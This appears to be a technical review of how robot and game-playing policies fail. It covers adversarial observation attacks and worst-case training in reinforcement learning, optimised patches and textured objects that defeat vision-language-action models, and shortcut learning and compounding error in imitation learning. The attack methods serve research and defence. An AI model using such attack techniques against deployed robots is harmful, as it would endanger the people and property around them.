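Unfamiliar input is only part of the explanation. Opponents that moved at random or stayed still were also unfamiliar, yet they won less than 1% of games in this contest and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. The successful adversary had searched among strange postures for those that this particular victim handled badly.

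Further training against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. Runners trained only against this opponent lost their ability to play against the normal blocker. Repeating the attack produced new adversaries that beat the retrained runners at least as often as before. These adversaries had to physically trip the runner, which is arguably some progress because tripping is a real way to stop a runner.

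### Training against the worst case

Practice against one adversary protects mainly against that adversary. A more ambitious defence trains the policy on the worst observation in a whole set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this idea a formal basis. The usual model of RL is the Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. Their *state-adversarial* version adds a set $B(s)$ of permitted false observations for each state and an adversary $\nu$ that picks one of them. The agent acts on the false observation, while the world moves on from the true state:

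$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s)), \qquad \nu(s) \in B(s), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a).$$

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is the best one from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy may not exist against the strongest adversary, at least among policies that act only on the current observation. Their counterexample has three states, and the adversary can make one look like another. The policy that would be optimal without an adversary always observes the wrong state, takes the wrong action and earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random earns some because false observations can't mislead it. When two states can look alike, improving the response to one may worsen the response to the other. The designer therefore has to decide which states matter more in order to define the most robust policy.

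The paper also proves that the loss in total reward is at most a constant $\alpha$ times the largest change in action probabilities that any permitted observation can cause. This bound gives a reason to train for stable actions, but it is loose. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while two policies' total rewards can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if no permitted observation changes the action probabilities by more than about 1%.

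For a DQN agent, which estimates the future reward $Q_\theta(s,a)$ of each action and takes the highest, the method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[ Q_\theta(\hat s, a) - Q_\theta(\hat s, a^*) \big],\; -c \Big\}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the preferred action for the unaltered image. The inner maximum is reached at the permitted image where a rival action's score is highest relative to that of $a^*$. Once $a^*$ leads by the margin $c$ on every permitted image, a larger lead brings no further benefit. The team approximated this maximum by gradient search in one version and by computing an upper bound in another. The bound can sometimes be used to prove that no permitted change will flip the action.

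Changes of at most 1/255 per pixel cut an ordinary DQN agent's score in Pong from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. Mixing attacked frames into the training data didn't help. The agent still scored −21 under attack, and its score without an attack fell to 10.1. With the penalty, it scored 21 with or without an attack, and the upper-bound version could certify every action in the tested games. The protection was less complete in other games. In Freeway, the gradient-search version scored 33.9 normally and 23.7 under attack, compared with 0 for the undefended agent under attack. Training time rose from about 15 hours on one graphics card to 40 or 50. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains the agent and a learned adversary in alternation.

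Training under attack has drawbacks besides computing time. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) point out that it can lower ordinary performance and that, on physical hardware, it would make a robot fall repeatedly. Their defence leaves the policy's weights unchanged and adds two networks. One learns what normal sequences of observations look like and flags those it cannot reconstruct, and the other replaces each flagged observation with an estimate of the true one. In simulated walking tasks, this protected policies about as well as training under attack did.

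Adversarial training can also replace one weakness with another. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) computed the smallest image changes that altered an agent's action, both for ordinary Atari agents and for agents trained adversarially with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues. For the adversarially trained agents, these changes lay more in low spatial frequencies, meaning smooth variations across large areas of the image instead of fine speckle. Korkmaz also blanked pixels one by one and measured how much worse the resulting action was. In the game RoadRunner, the pixels that the ordinary agent was sensitive to lay in a part of the screen that the player can't reach. Adversarial training removed some sensitivities to individual pixels and created others.

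A uniform change in brightness has the lowest possible spatial frequency. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found a range of brightness shifts that barely affected ordinary agents but made the performance of adversarially trained agents collapse. The pattern has exceptions. In the game BankHeist, a blur that reduced the ordinary agent's score by 98% had almost no effect on one type of defended agent, though another type lost as much as the ordinary agent.

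### Patches, painted objects and RobustVLA

Published attacks give little reason to think that pretraining on internet images makes VLAs harder to fool than small game-playing networks. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) placed a small, colourful patch in view of OpenVLA's camera. The patch is plainly visible to people. Like the fake ball in Pong, it changes a few pixels a lot, so it can also work as a physical object. OpenVLA's action bins are narrow, so shifting an output into the next bin barely affects the arm. The researchers therefore had to optimise the patch for large movement errors. It raised failure rates by as much as 100% in simulation and 43% on a physical robot.

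That attack used the whole model's weights, but Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, needed only those of the encoders, which turn images and words into internal representations. Their patch changes the image's representation and how it relates to the instruction's, and it isn't designed for any particular robot arm. It substantially increased failures on LIBERO in several VLAs, and OpenVLA was the least resistant. Fine-tuning OpenVLA's visual encoder to give similar representations with and without a patch made the model more resistant, including to the earlier patches of Wang and colleagues. At least part of the weakness must therefore lie in the visual encoder.

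*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced flat patches with a sphere whose surface texture was optimised to cause failure. Placing the sphere within the robot's view reduced the average success of π0 and another VLA, RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%, and to near zero in complex scenes. Ordinary irrelevant objects did much less harm in *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), lowering π0's success on LIBERO from 96.0% to 93.1%. The two experiments used different scenes, but the contrast suggests that the sphere's texture matters much more than the presence of an extra object.

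RobustVLA itself applies worst-case training to VLAs. An imitation-trained policy has no simulator in which to practise under attack, so the method works on the recorded demonstrations. Write $L(o, A)$ for the model's usual training loss on an observation $o$ and a demonstrated action chunk $A$. In simplified form, the new objective is

$$\min_\theta \; L(o, A) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{out}} \max_{\delta} L(o, A+\delta) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{in}} \max_{\omega} L(\omega(o), A).$$

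The second term adds the small action error $\delta$ that the model fits worst. The third alters the input with a corruption $\omega$, such as blur or a reworded instruction, and keeps the demonstrated action as the target, which is right only if the change should not affect what the robot does. At each training step, an algorithm picks the type of corruption that has recently raised the loss most, with a bonus for types it has seldom tried. The method also adds worst-case pixel noise of up to 8/255.

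Guo and colleagues tested the result under 17 kinds of disturbance. The table shows π0's success rates (%) on LIBERO before and after this training.

| Disturbance | π0 | π0 with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 93.8 |
| Random image noise | 51.4 | 93.8 |
| Image rotation | 73.3 | 94.4 |
| Reworded instruction (word level) | 78.7 | 91.3 |
| Constant bias added to actions | 23.0 | 42.3 |
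| External force on the arm | 37.1 | 40.8 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 76.6 |

RobustVLA loses only half a point of ordinary performance, much less than the early attempts on Atari suggested. Choosing the corruptions carefully also mattered. A version that picked them at random during training averaged 61.8%, slightly below plain π0. On a real arm, with 25 demonstrations of picking up a bowl, π0 succeeded 37.5% of the time under disturbance and RobustVLA 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, π0 reached 65.0% and RobustVLA 95.0%, so extra data of the same kind closed only part of the gap.

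The gains were largest under corruptions of the input, which the training imitated. Under external force, which the training did not include, the gain was less than four points. RobustVLA is good evidence that worst-case training can improve a VLA's tolerance of ordinary faults. But none of the 17 disturbances was an optimised patch or texture, so the results do not show whether the method would stop the attacks of Wang, Xu or Yang and their colleagues.

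### Worst-case failure and ordinary use

A policy that fails under an optimised perturbation may cope perfectly well with random noise of the same size. Zhang and colleagues measured both on simulated walking robots that read joint positions and speeds instead of images. The figures are average rewards, with the same limit on the noise in each row:

| Robot | No noise | Random noise | Strongest attack | Strongest attack after worst-case training |
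|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 4,690 |

Random noise reduced the untrained policies' reward by at most 8%, while the strongest attack reduced it by at least 77%. In the linear example, the worst-case shift is 168 times the typical random one, so independent pixel noise would essentially never produce it, however long the robot ran. A policy's failure rate under an optimised attack is therefore a poor estimate of how often it will fail in a kitchen where nobody is trying to defeat it, but it is the relevant measure where other people control part of the scene and have a reason to interfere.

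Many ordinary changes, however, are correlated across pixels. Brighter light raises all pixel values together, and in the linear model a rise of $b$ in every pixel shifts the score by $b\sum_i w_i$. If the positive and negative weights nearly cancel, leaving an average of 0.001, ten grey levels of extra brightness shift the score by $(10/255) \times 28{,}224 \times 0.001 \approx 1.1$, as much as the optimised attack did.

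Small shifts and rotations of the image can be as harmful as an optimised perturbation. In BankHeist, Korkmaz found that moving the image by one pixel in each direction reduced an ordinary agent's score by 98.5%, and rotating it by 1.4° reduced it by 99.7%, compared with 98.2% for an optimised perturbation. An agent trained on one fixed rendering of a game can therefore fail under changes chosen without any knowledge of its weights. The size of each change differed from game to game, so these results don't show how often a randomly chosen change would do such damage.

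Protection against tiny perturbations also does not carry over to the changes described in the previous section. A certificate for changes of up to 1/255 covers only images in which every pixel stays within one grey level of its original value. When a camera moves and the edge of a white bowl crosses a pixel, that pixel can change by more than a hundred levels.

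## How imitation learning picks up wrong cues and lets errors grow

Changed inputs do so much damage partly because a policy trained by imitation can have low error on the demonstrations and still rely on the wrong cues to choose its actions. Low error on the demonstrations also does not limit how far the robot drifts once its mistakes take it somewhere the demonstrator never went.

### Several cues can fit the same demonstrations

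Suppose that in half of the demonstrations a bowl stands on the left of the table and camera A records the scene, while in the other half the bowl stands on the right and camera B records it. One policy could locate the bowl and reach for it. Another could recognise the camera's view and reach left for A and right for B. Write $u$ for the part of the observation that should determine the action, here the bowl's position, and $v$ for the rest, here the view. In these recordings the view determines the position, so some function $g$ gives $u = g(v)$ in every example, and

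$$\pi(a \mid u) = \pi(a \mid g(v)) \quad \text{for every example in } D.$$

The two policies therefore get the same score on the training objective. Testing them on held-out demonstrations doesn't distinguish them either, because the camera view predicts the bowl's position there too. The policies differ only when camera A films a bowl on the right, and $D$ contains no such scene. Researchers call a cue like the camera view a *shortcut*, because it predicts the correct action in the training data but not in general.

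### The brake light

Some shortcuts arise from the demonstrator's own behaviour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but A has learned to brake when the light is on. Only B drives well, because it has to use a pedestrian in the road as its cue for braking.

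The light predicts braking well because braking lasts for many time steps. Suppose the driver brakes for 50 time steps in every 500, and the light at each step shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" then matches the driver's action 99.6% of the time, missing only the step when braking starts and the step when it stops. But a car that follows this rule and starts with the light off never brakes, because only braking turns the light on.

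The light is an effect of braking, but the network has treated it as a cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as the common cause of the light and the braking. An experimenter could expose the mistake by switching the light on by hand, since the human driver would not brake in response. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting the demonstrator's response to such interventions requires knowing which inputs cause the demonstrator's actions. Which inputs those are generally can't be determined from the recordings alone.

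Their experiments deliberately created the same situation in five environments: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version, the policy also received the previous action, which was printed as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. In the "original" version, the Atari images were unaltered, and random noise replaced the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper. Both versions used the same network architecture and demonstrations.

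All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the original policy approached the demonstrator's reward, while the confounded policy needed many more to do equally well or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted the held-out demonstrations better than the original policy but scored lower when it played, so choosing between them by their error on demonstrations would have selected the worse player.

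In real systems, a history of past positions can reveal the last action even though it isn't printed on the screen. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained driving policies in the realistic video game GTA V with and without the car's recent path as an input. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it covered 46% less distance, needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The spread around these averages is wide, and the experiment isolates the cause less cleanly than the one with the printed action, but two earlier driving projects had also found that history made imitation worse.

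De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to search for the true causes in two stages. First, they train one network on randomly chosen subsets of the inputs, so it contains a policy for every subset. Then they try some of these policies in the environment and use the rewards to infer which inputs help. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen trial episodes were enough to find the correct set.

The search works only if each input number represents one factor. For the Atari games, De Haan and colleagues therefore compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers with a network that tends to separate the factors in a scene. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the printed number. The method gets extra information from the rewards, which the demonstrations did not include. It can also get extra information by asking the demonstrator what to do in states where the candidate policies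 disagree, but this variant did not work in the Atari games.

### Shortcuts from pooled datasets

Most VLAs learn from data that many laboratories recorded separately, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that this separation itself leads policies to learn shortcuts. They studied Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a pool of more than a million robot episodes used in training OpenVLA and π0. In one simulated test, they told three OXE-trained policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the pooled datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead, a task found only in a different dataset.

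To measure the variety within a dataset, the team used pretrained vision networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of numbers. They then computed

$$S = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\big]},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the lists for two randomly chosen episodes and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The more the images resemble each other, the lower $S$ is. Every one of the 27 OXE datasets they examined scored far below common image datasets. Even the comparatively varied DROID was several orders of magnitude lower. The robot datasets also formed separate clusters with almost no overlap, while the image datasets were intermingled.

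A small calculation shows how this creates a shortcut. Suppose a developer pools two equally large datasets that share no camera views and no tasks, and that view and task are independent within each. The view then shows which dataset a scene comes from, which is one bit of information about the task. Xing and colleagues divide this shared information $I(u,v)$ by the average entropy of task and view, where the entropy $H$ measures variety in bits:

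$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{4+C}.$$

Here $C$ is the sum of the task and view entropies within the two datasets. If each dataset has one view and one task, $C = 0$ and $\bar I = 1$, so the view determines the task. If each dataset has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C = 8$ and $\bar I = 1/3$.

More variety therefore weakens the shortcut by this measure, but the view still provides one bit of information about the task, enough to rule out half of the tasks. Overlap between the datasets can remove that information. If both datasets contain the same views and tasks equally often, the view no longer helps to predict the task.

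Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, then gave it each instruction from the other viewpoint. It succeeded in only 20% of trials and often carried out the task it had seen from that viewpoint in training. They scored this tendency at 0.6, where 0 means no reliance on the shortcut. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%, although the training data still lacked the swapped combinations.

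If the four combinations of view and instruction in the new data are equally common, $\bar I$ is still 0.4, so the correlation remains. But each view now occurs with two different tasks, so a policy that ignored the instruction would choose the wrong task half the time during training. It therefore has to learn to use the instruction. Another remedy, generating synthetic images of each demonstration from the other viewpoint, raised success to 55%.

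Simulated tests on LIBERO's Spatial suite gave the same general result for three models: π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy. When each half of the training data had little variety and the gap between the halves was large, the models failed every trial with swapped combinations. A wider range of camera views in each half, or a smaller gap between the halves, produced some successes. More object positions helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it takes no language instruction to indicate which object matters.

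More varied training data can also make generalisation worse. When the team increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on new combinations fell to zero. Each viewpoint now identified a single task. A developer who adds cameras or laboratories to a dataset therefore also has to mix them across tasks.

The full OXE collection is much messier than two matched halves, and Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts policies trained on it use. They suggest that networks first learn the cues that vary most between datasets. In OXE, images differ more between datasets than instructions do, which could explain why the policies rely more on the scene than on the instructions.

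### How small errors become large ones

Even a policy that uses the right cues will make some mistakes. A robot's mistake changes what its cameras record next, so the policy may then face a situation that the demonstrations do not cover. This problem does not arise in ordinary image classification, where a mistake on one picture has no effect on the next.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let a task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $J(\pi)$ be the total expected cost of policy $\pi$. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's at step $t$, measured in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of the $\epsilon_t$. For a deterministic demonstrator $\pi^*$,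 the bound follows in three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $i$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_i$.
2. The probability that the policy has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, which is no more than $T\epsilon$.
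3. After a mistake, a low error on the demonstrations guarantees nothing, so the worst case is an extra cost of 1 at every remaining step.

Adding up the extra cost over all steps gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i \;\le\; T^2\epsilon.$$

The extra cost can't exceed $T$, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\epsilon$.

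Take a policy with a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps. If it never recovers, it has lost step $t$ whenever it has made an error at or before $t$, which has probability $1-0.99^t$. The expected number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^t\big) \approx 37.$$

A policy that recovers at once loses only the steps on which it errs, which is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ step on average. On a task of 10 steps, it would lose about 0.1 steps, and the policy that can't recover would lose about 0.5. Making the task ten times longer multiplies the steps lost by ten for the policy that recovers and by about 70 for the one that can't. Recovery can also matter more than accuracy. If the error rate of the policy that can't recover fell to 0.1%, it would still lose about 4.9 of the 100 steps, more than the other policy loses with an error rate of 1%.

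Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the matching bound for a task that allows recovery. Let $u$ now be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a series of runs in which the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator finishes the task. Two neighbouring runs, with the handover at $t-1$ and at $t$, differ only in who acts at step $t$. That matters only if the two would choose different actions, and then by at most $u$. Summing over the steps gives

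$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ now means the error rate in the situations the policy itself brings about, including those that follow its mistakes. A low error rate on the demonstrations does not guarantee a low error rate in these situations.

The other condition is that $u$ stays small, and whether it does depends on the task. If the gripper misses a bowl by a centimetre, a competent operator can correct the movement in a few steps. If the gripper drops a glass on the floor, no later action can undo the mistake, and $u$ can be as large as $T$. The linear bound is then no better than the quadratic one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise finds that, in the worst case, an algorithm that can consult the demonstrator during training can't improve on plain imitation.

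### DAgger

To reduce the error rate in the policy's own situations, a developer can collect training data there. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works as follows:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself. In some versions, the demonstrator takes over for a share of the steps, and this share shrinks from round to round.
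3. For each situation that came up, the demonstrator supplies the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The answers in step 3 differ from ordinary demonstrations because the policy's mistakes determine which situations the demonstrator responds to. If the policy steers too close to the edge of a road, the next dataset includes images from that position, paired with the steering needed to move back.

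Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. A linear policy learned to steer from a human player, using images of 25 × 19 pixels. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of training and never fell off after 15.

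In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitating policy often got stuck against obstacles, where the planner had never been, so the recordings contained no example of how to get free. More recordings from the planner didn't help, but DAgger added these situations to the training data, and the policy eventually learned to get unstuck. The policy also received its last six actions as input, so a tendency to repeat them may have contributed, though the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

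DAgger is awkward to use on a robot arm because the operator has to specify the correct movement while the policy is in control, without feeling how the arm responds. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes such corrections as time-consuming and unnatural with remote control. The policy also has to make its mistakes on real hardware before the operator can correct them.

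### Recovery demonstrations and action chunks

A demonstrator can also record recoveries in advance. One method, noise injection, adds a small random disturbance to each movement as the robot carries it out, but records the movement the demonstrator intended. The disturbance pushes the arm off course, and the recording shows how the demonstrator brings it back. Unlike DAgger, it needs only one round of data collection and no trained policy.

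Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) recommend mixing demonstrations recorded with and without added noise in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Noise shifts the average path, so a policy trained only on noisy demonstrations can learn a slightly wrong route. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in several rounds. However, Zhao and colleagues warn that in fine manipulation, added noise can make the demonstration fail.

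Zhao and colleagues chose a different remedy, action chunks, which π0 also uses. Their policy, ACT, controls two robot arms that take 50 commands a second. With chunks of 100 actions, a 400-step task requires only four decisions, so the policy has far fewer chances to react badly to an unfamiliar image. They trained separate policies with different chunk lengths on two simulated tasks, using either human or scripted demonstrations. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 or 400, which they attribute to the arms reacting too rarely and such long sequences being hard to predict.

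Chunking reduces the number of decisions but not necessarily the number of errors, because a chunk of 100 actions is harder to predict than one action. Since $\epsilon$ changes along with the number of decisions, we can't tell from the $T^2\epsilon$ bound whether this trade-off is worthwhile. A theory of chunking has to account for how the physical system responds to small errors.

### Continuous actions and stability

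The quadratic bound counts how often the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. This suits a game controller with a few buttons, but a robot's actions are continuous, and a learned policy almost never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that a policy can come within about $1/n$ of a simple demonstrator after $n$ examples and still have an error rate of 100% by this count. Then $\epsilon = 1$, and the bound does not rule out a loss at every step. A useful theory therefore has to measure the size of the errors.

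One might expect small errors to be harmless in a *stable* system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this is not enough. They construct tasks in which the system is stable both by itself and under the demonstrator's control, and in which a policy can match the demonstrations to within a small error $\epsilon_n$. For any smooth policy that chooses one action at a time without randomness, there is a version of the task in which the error during use is at least proportional to

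$$\min\Big\{1.05^{\,T}\epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply the policy's output may change and how sharply it may bend. At 5% per step, an error grows about 130-fold in 100 steps, unless it reaches the second limit first. Adding the same amount of random noise to the policy's actions in every situation does not avoid the problem.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations, because the demonstrator never deviates in one particular direction. Let $a$ be the strength of the policy's reaction to a deviation in that direction. If the policy imitates the demonstrator correctly everywhere else, each step multiplies the deviation by

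$$|1+\mu+a| \;\text{ in the first system,}\qquad |a-1+\tfrac{\mu}{4}| \;\text{ in the second,}$$

for a constant $\mu$ between 0 and ½. Keeping the first factor below 1 requires $a$ to be less than $-\mu$. Keeping the second below 1 requires $a$ to be greater than $-\mu/4$. No reaction satisfies both conditions, and the demonstrations don't show which system the robot is in. Sending no commands at all would be safe in either system, but it would not reproduce the demonstrated behaviour.

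Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. As training went on, the policy's error fell on held-out demonstrations but rose in use. Diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary with the situation, did better than plain imitation, and executing chunks of four or eight actions helped further. These worst-case constructions show that rapid drift is possible even when imitation is accurate and the robot is stable, but they don't show that an ordinary robot arm drifts at 5% per step.

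Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues explain that chunks help because the policy can't react to its own deviations while the robot carries out a chunk, and so can't amplify them. If the system is stable, the deviations shrink before the policy next chooses an action. The researchers prove that if the chunks are long enough, the total error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts. The length needed grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The robot has to execute the chunk, since predicting many actions and carrying out only the first does not provide this protection. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, the robot succeeded much more often when it executed slightly longer chunks.

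A PD controller like the one in π0.7 makes the arm roughly stable in this sense, but it doesn't stabilise everything the arm touches. For example, a cup that the gripper knocks over stays on its side. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the system is unstable, no algorithm that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. The demonstrations then have to cover states near the usual path as well, which noise injection can achieve if the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances.

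### Drift on real robots

Zhao and colleagues' hardest real task shows how a small error grows. One arm lifts a velcro cable tie, the other grasps its tail in mid-air, and together they push the tail through a loop that measures 3 by 25 millimetres. An error of a few millimetres in the first grasp affects the second and can grow to more than 10 millimetres at the loop. ACT completed the first stage in 92% of trials, the first two in 40% and all three in 20%. If each stage had succeeded as often as the first, independently of the others, ACT would have completed all three in about 78% of trials.

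Growing error is probably only part of the explanation. The later stages are harder in themselves, and the black tie was difficult to see against the dark background. ACT was also much more reliable on other tasks with several stages, such as inserting a battery into a remote control (96%) and putting a shoe on a model foot (92%). A policy can still succeed at a long task if it can correct its errors or the task tolerates them.

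Larger models still drift. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) compared ACT with OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and RDT-1B on a two-armed robot. The recurring failures they list include drift over long tasks, near-miss grasps and objects released too early. The large drops in performance on LIBERO when the starting pose changes fit the same account, because an arm that starts in an unfamiliar position faces much the same problem as one that has drifted there.

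### How wrong cues and growing errors combine

A shortcut can cause the first error, and the error can then make the shortcut more misleading. On the human driver's recordings, the brake-light rule was wrong at 2 steps in 500. When the policy drives using this rule, its first failure to brake leaves the light off, so it keeps failing to brake, missing all 50 steps where the human would have braked. Its error rate rises from 0.4% to 10%, even if the car avoids a crash. The pedestrian is still in plain view, so the situation is no harder than before, but the policy's own inaction keeps producing the wrong cue.

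Robot arms can get caught in a similar loop. Operators sometimes pause during a demonstration, and the image hardly changes while they do. A policy that chooses one action at a time can learn that a motionless arm usually stays motionless. If the arm stops at such a point, the next image is almost the same, so the policy makes the same decision again. Zhao and colleagues observed that robots running earlier imitation methods could pause indefinitely in certain states. Action chunks can carry the arm through a pause without giving the policy a history of past actions. Adding that history would bring back the risk of the brake-light error.

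A camera shortcut could have the same effect. Suppose the view from camera A leads π0 to reach for the wrong object. As the gripper approaches, the wrist camera shows that object in close-up. In every demonstration with this close-up, the arm went on to grasp the object, so the first mistake has produced further evidence for the wrong task. Only the written instruction still indicates the right one.

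The remedies address different parts of this loop. Demonstrations that mix cameras and tasks, as in Xing and colleagues' experiment with the third object, remove the reason to rely on the camera view but don't teach the arm to return from an unfamiliar position. Noise injection teaches the arm to return, but the policy can still infer the task from the view if every disturbed demonstration pairs camera A with the same task. Chunking limits how often the policy reacts to its own errors, but if a wrong cue determines the chunk, the robot spends longer on the wrong task before its next observation.

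DAgger can repair both faults because it collects the demonstrator's answers in the situations that the policy's mistakes produce. In the driving example, these would include images with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off, labelled "brake". But DAgger may need many answers. In de Haan and colleagues' confounded tasks, it took hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match the results of their targeted search, which used far fewer. DAgger also corrects only the cues that fail where it is run. If the policy practises only with camera A on the left-hand bowl and camera B on the right-hand one, the demonstrator's answers will always agree with the shortcut.

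## Reinforcement-learning agents in altered environments

An agent trained by reinforcement learning practises recovering from its own mistakes, but it can still learn shortcuts. If a cue indicates the right action everywhere in the training environment, the agent can make any number of mistakes without reaching a situation where the cue fails. Researchers look for such cues by training an agent, fixing its weights and testing it in an altered version of the game.

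### New levels of a familiar game

The mildest change is a new level of the same game. To test how agents handle it, Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun (2019), a platform game, and then Procgen, a suite of games with different demands. In both, a program generates the levels, so an experimenter can train an agent on a fixed set and test it on new ones from the same generator. The generalisation gap is the difference between the agent's average scores on the two sets. It is a fairly pure measure of overfitting to a limited sample of levels, because the new levels do not differ systematically from the old ones.

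Training on 200 levels, the number recommended for Procgen's easy mode, does not remove the gap between an agent's reward on training levels and its reward on new ones. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) studied four of the games, Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, because earlier work had found a large gap in each. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. When they cut the number of training levels in Maze to 50, the agent's reward on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from.

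Training on more levels helps an agent generalise only to the kinds of variation that the level generator produces. If every generated level shares a regularity, an agent that relies on it will do as well on new levels as it did in training. Detecting this reliance requires testing the agent on levels without the regularity, which the generator never produces.

### Making the game easier

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games to make them simpler. Most earlier robustness tests had made the task harder, and a drop in an agent's score on a harder task is difficult to interpret because a person's score would probably fall too. A player who has understood a game should do at least as well on an easier version of it.

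In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the simplified version removes the moving traffic. In Kangaroo, the monkeys that attack the player no longer appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle freezes.

HackAtari, the software behind these changes, edits the game's memory while it runs. The Atari 2600 had 128 bytes of working memory, which held whatever changed during play, such as object positions and the score. The game's program is stored on the cartridge as compiled code, which is hard to read and harder to rewrite, so HackAtari leaves it unchanged and overwrites selected bytes of working memory instead. For instance, repeatedly writing the same value to the byte for a paddle's vertical position holds the paddle still. The emulator then draws the next frame from the altered memory, and the agent receives an ordinary-looking picture of a slightly different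 game.

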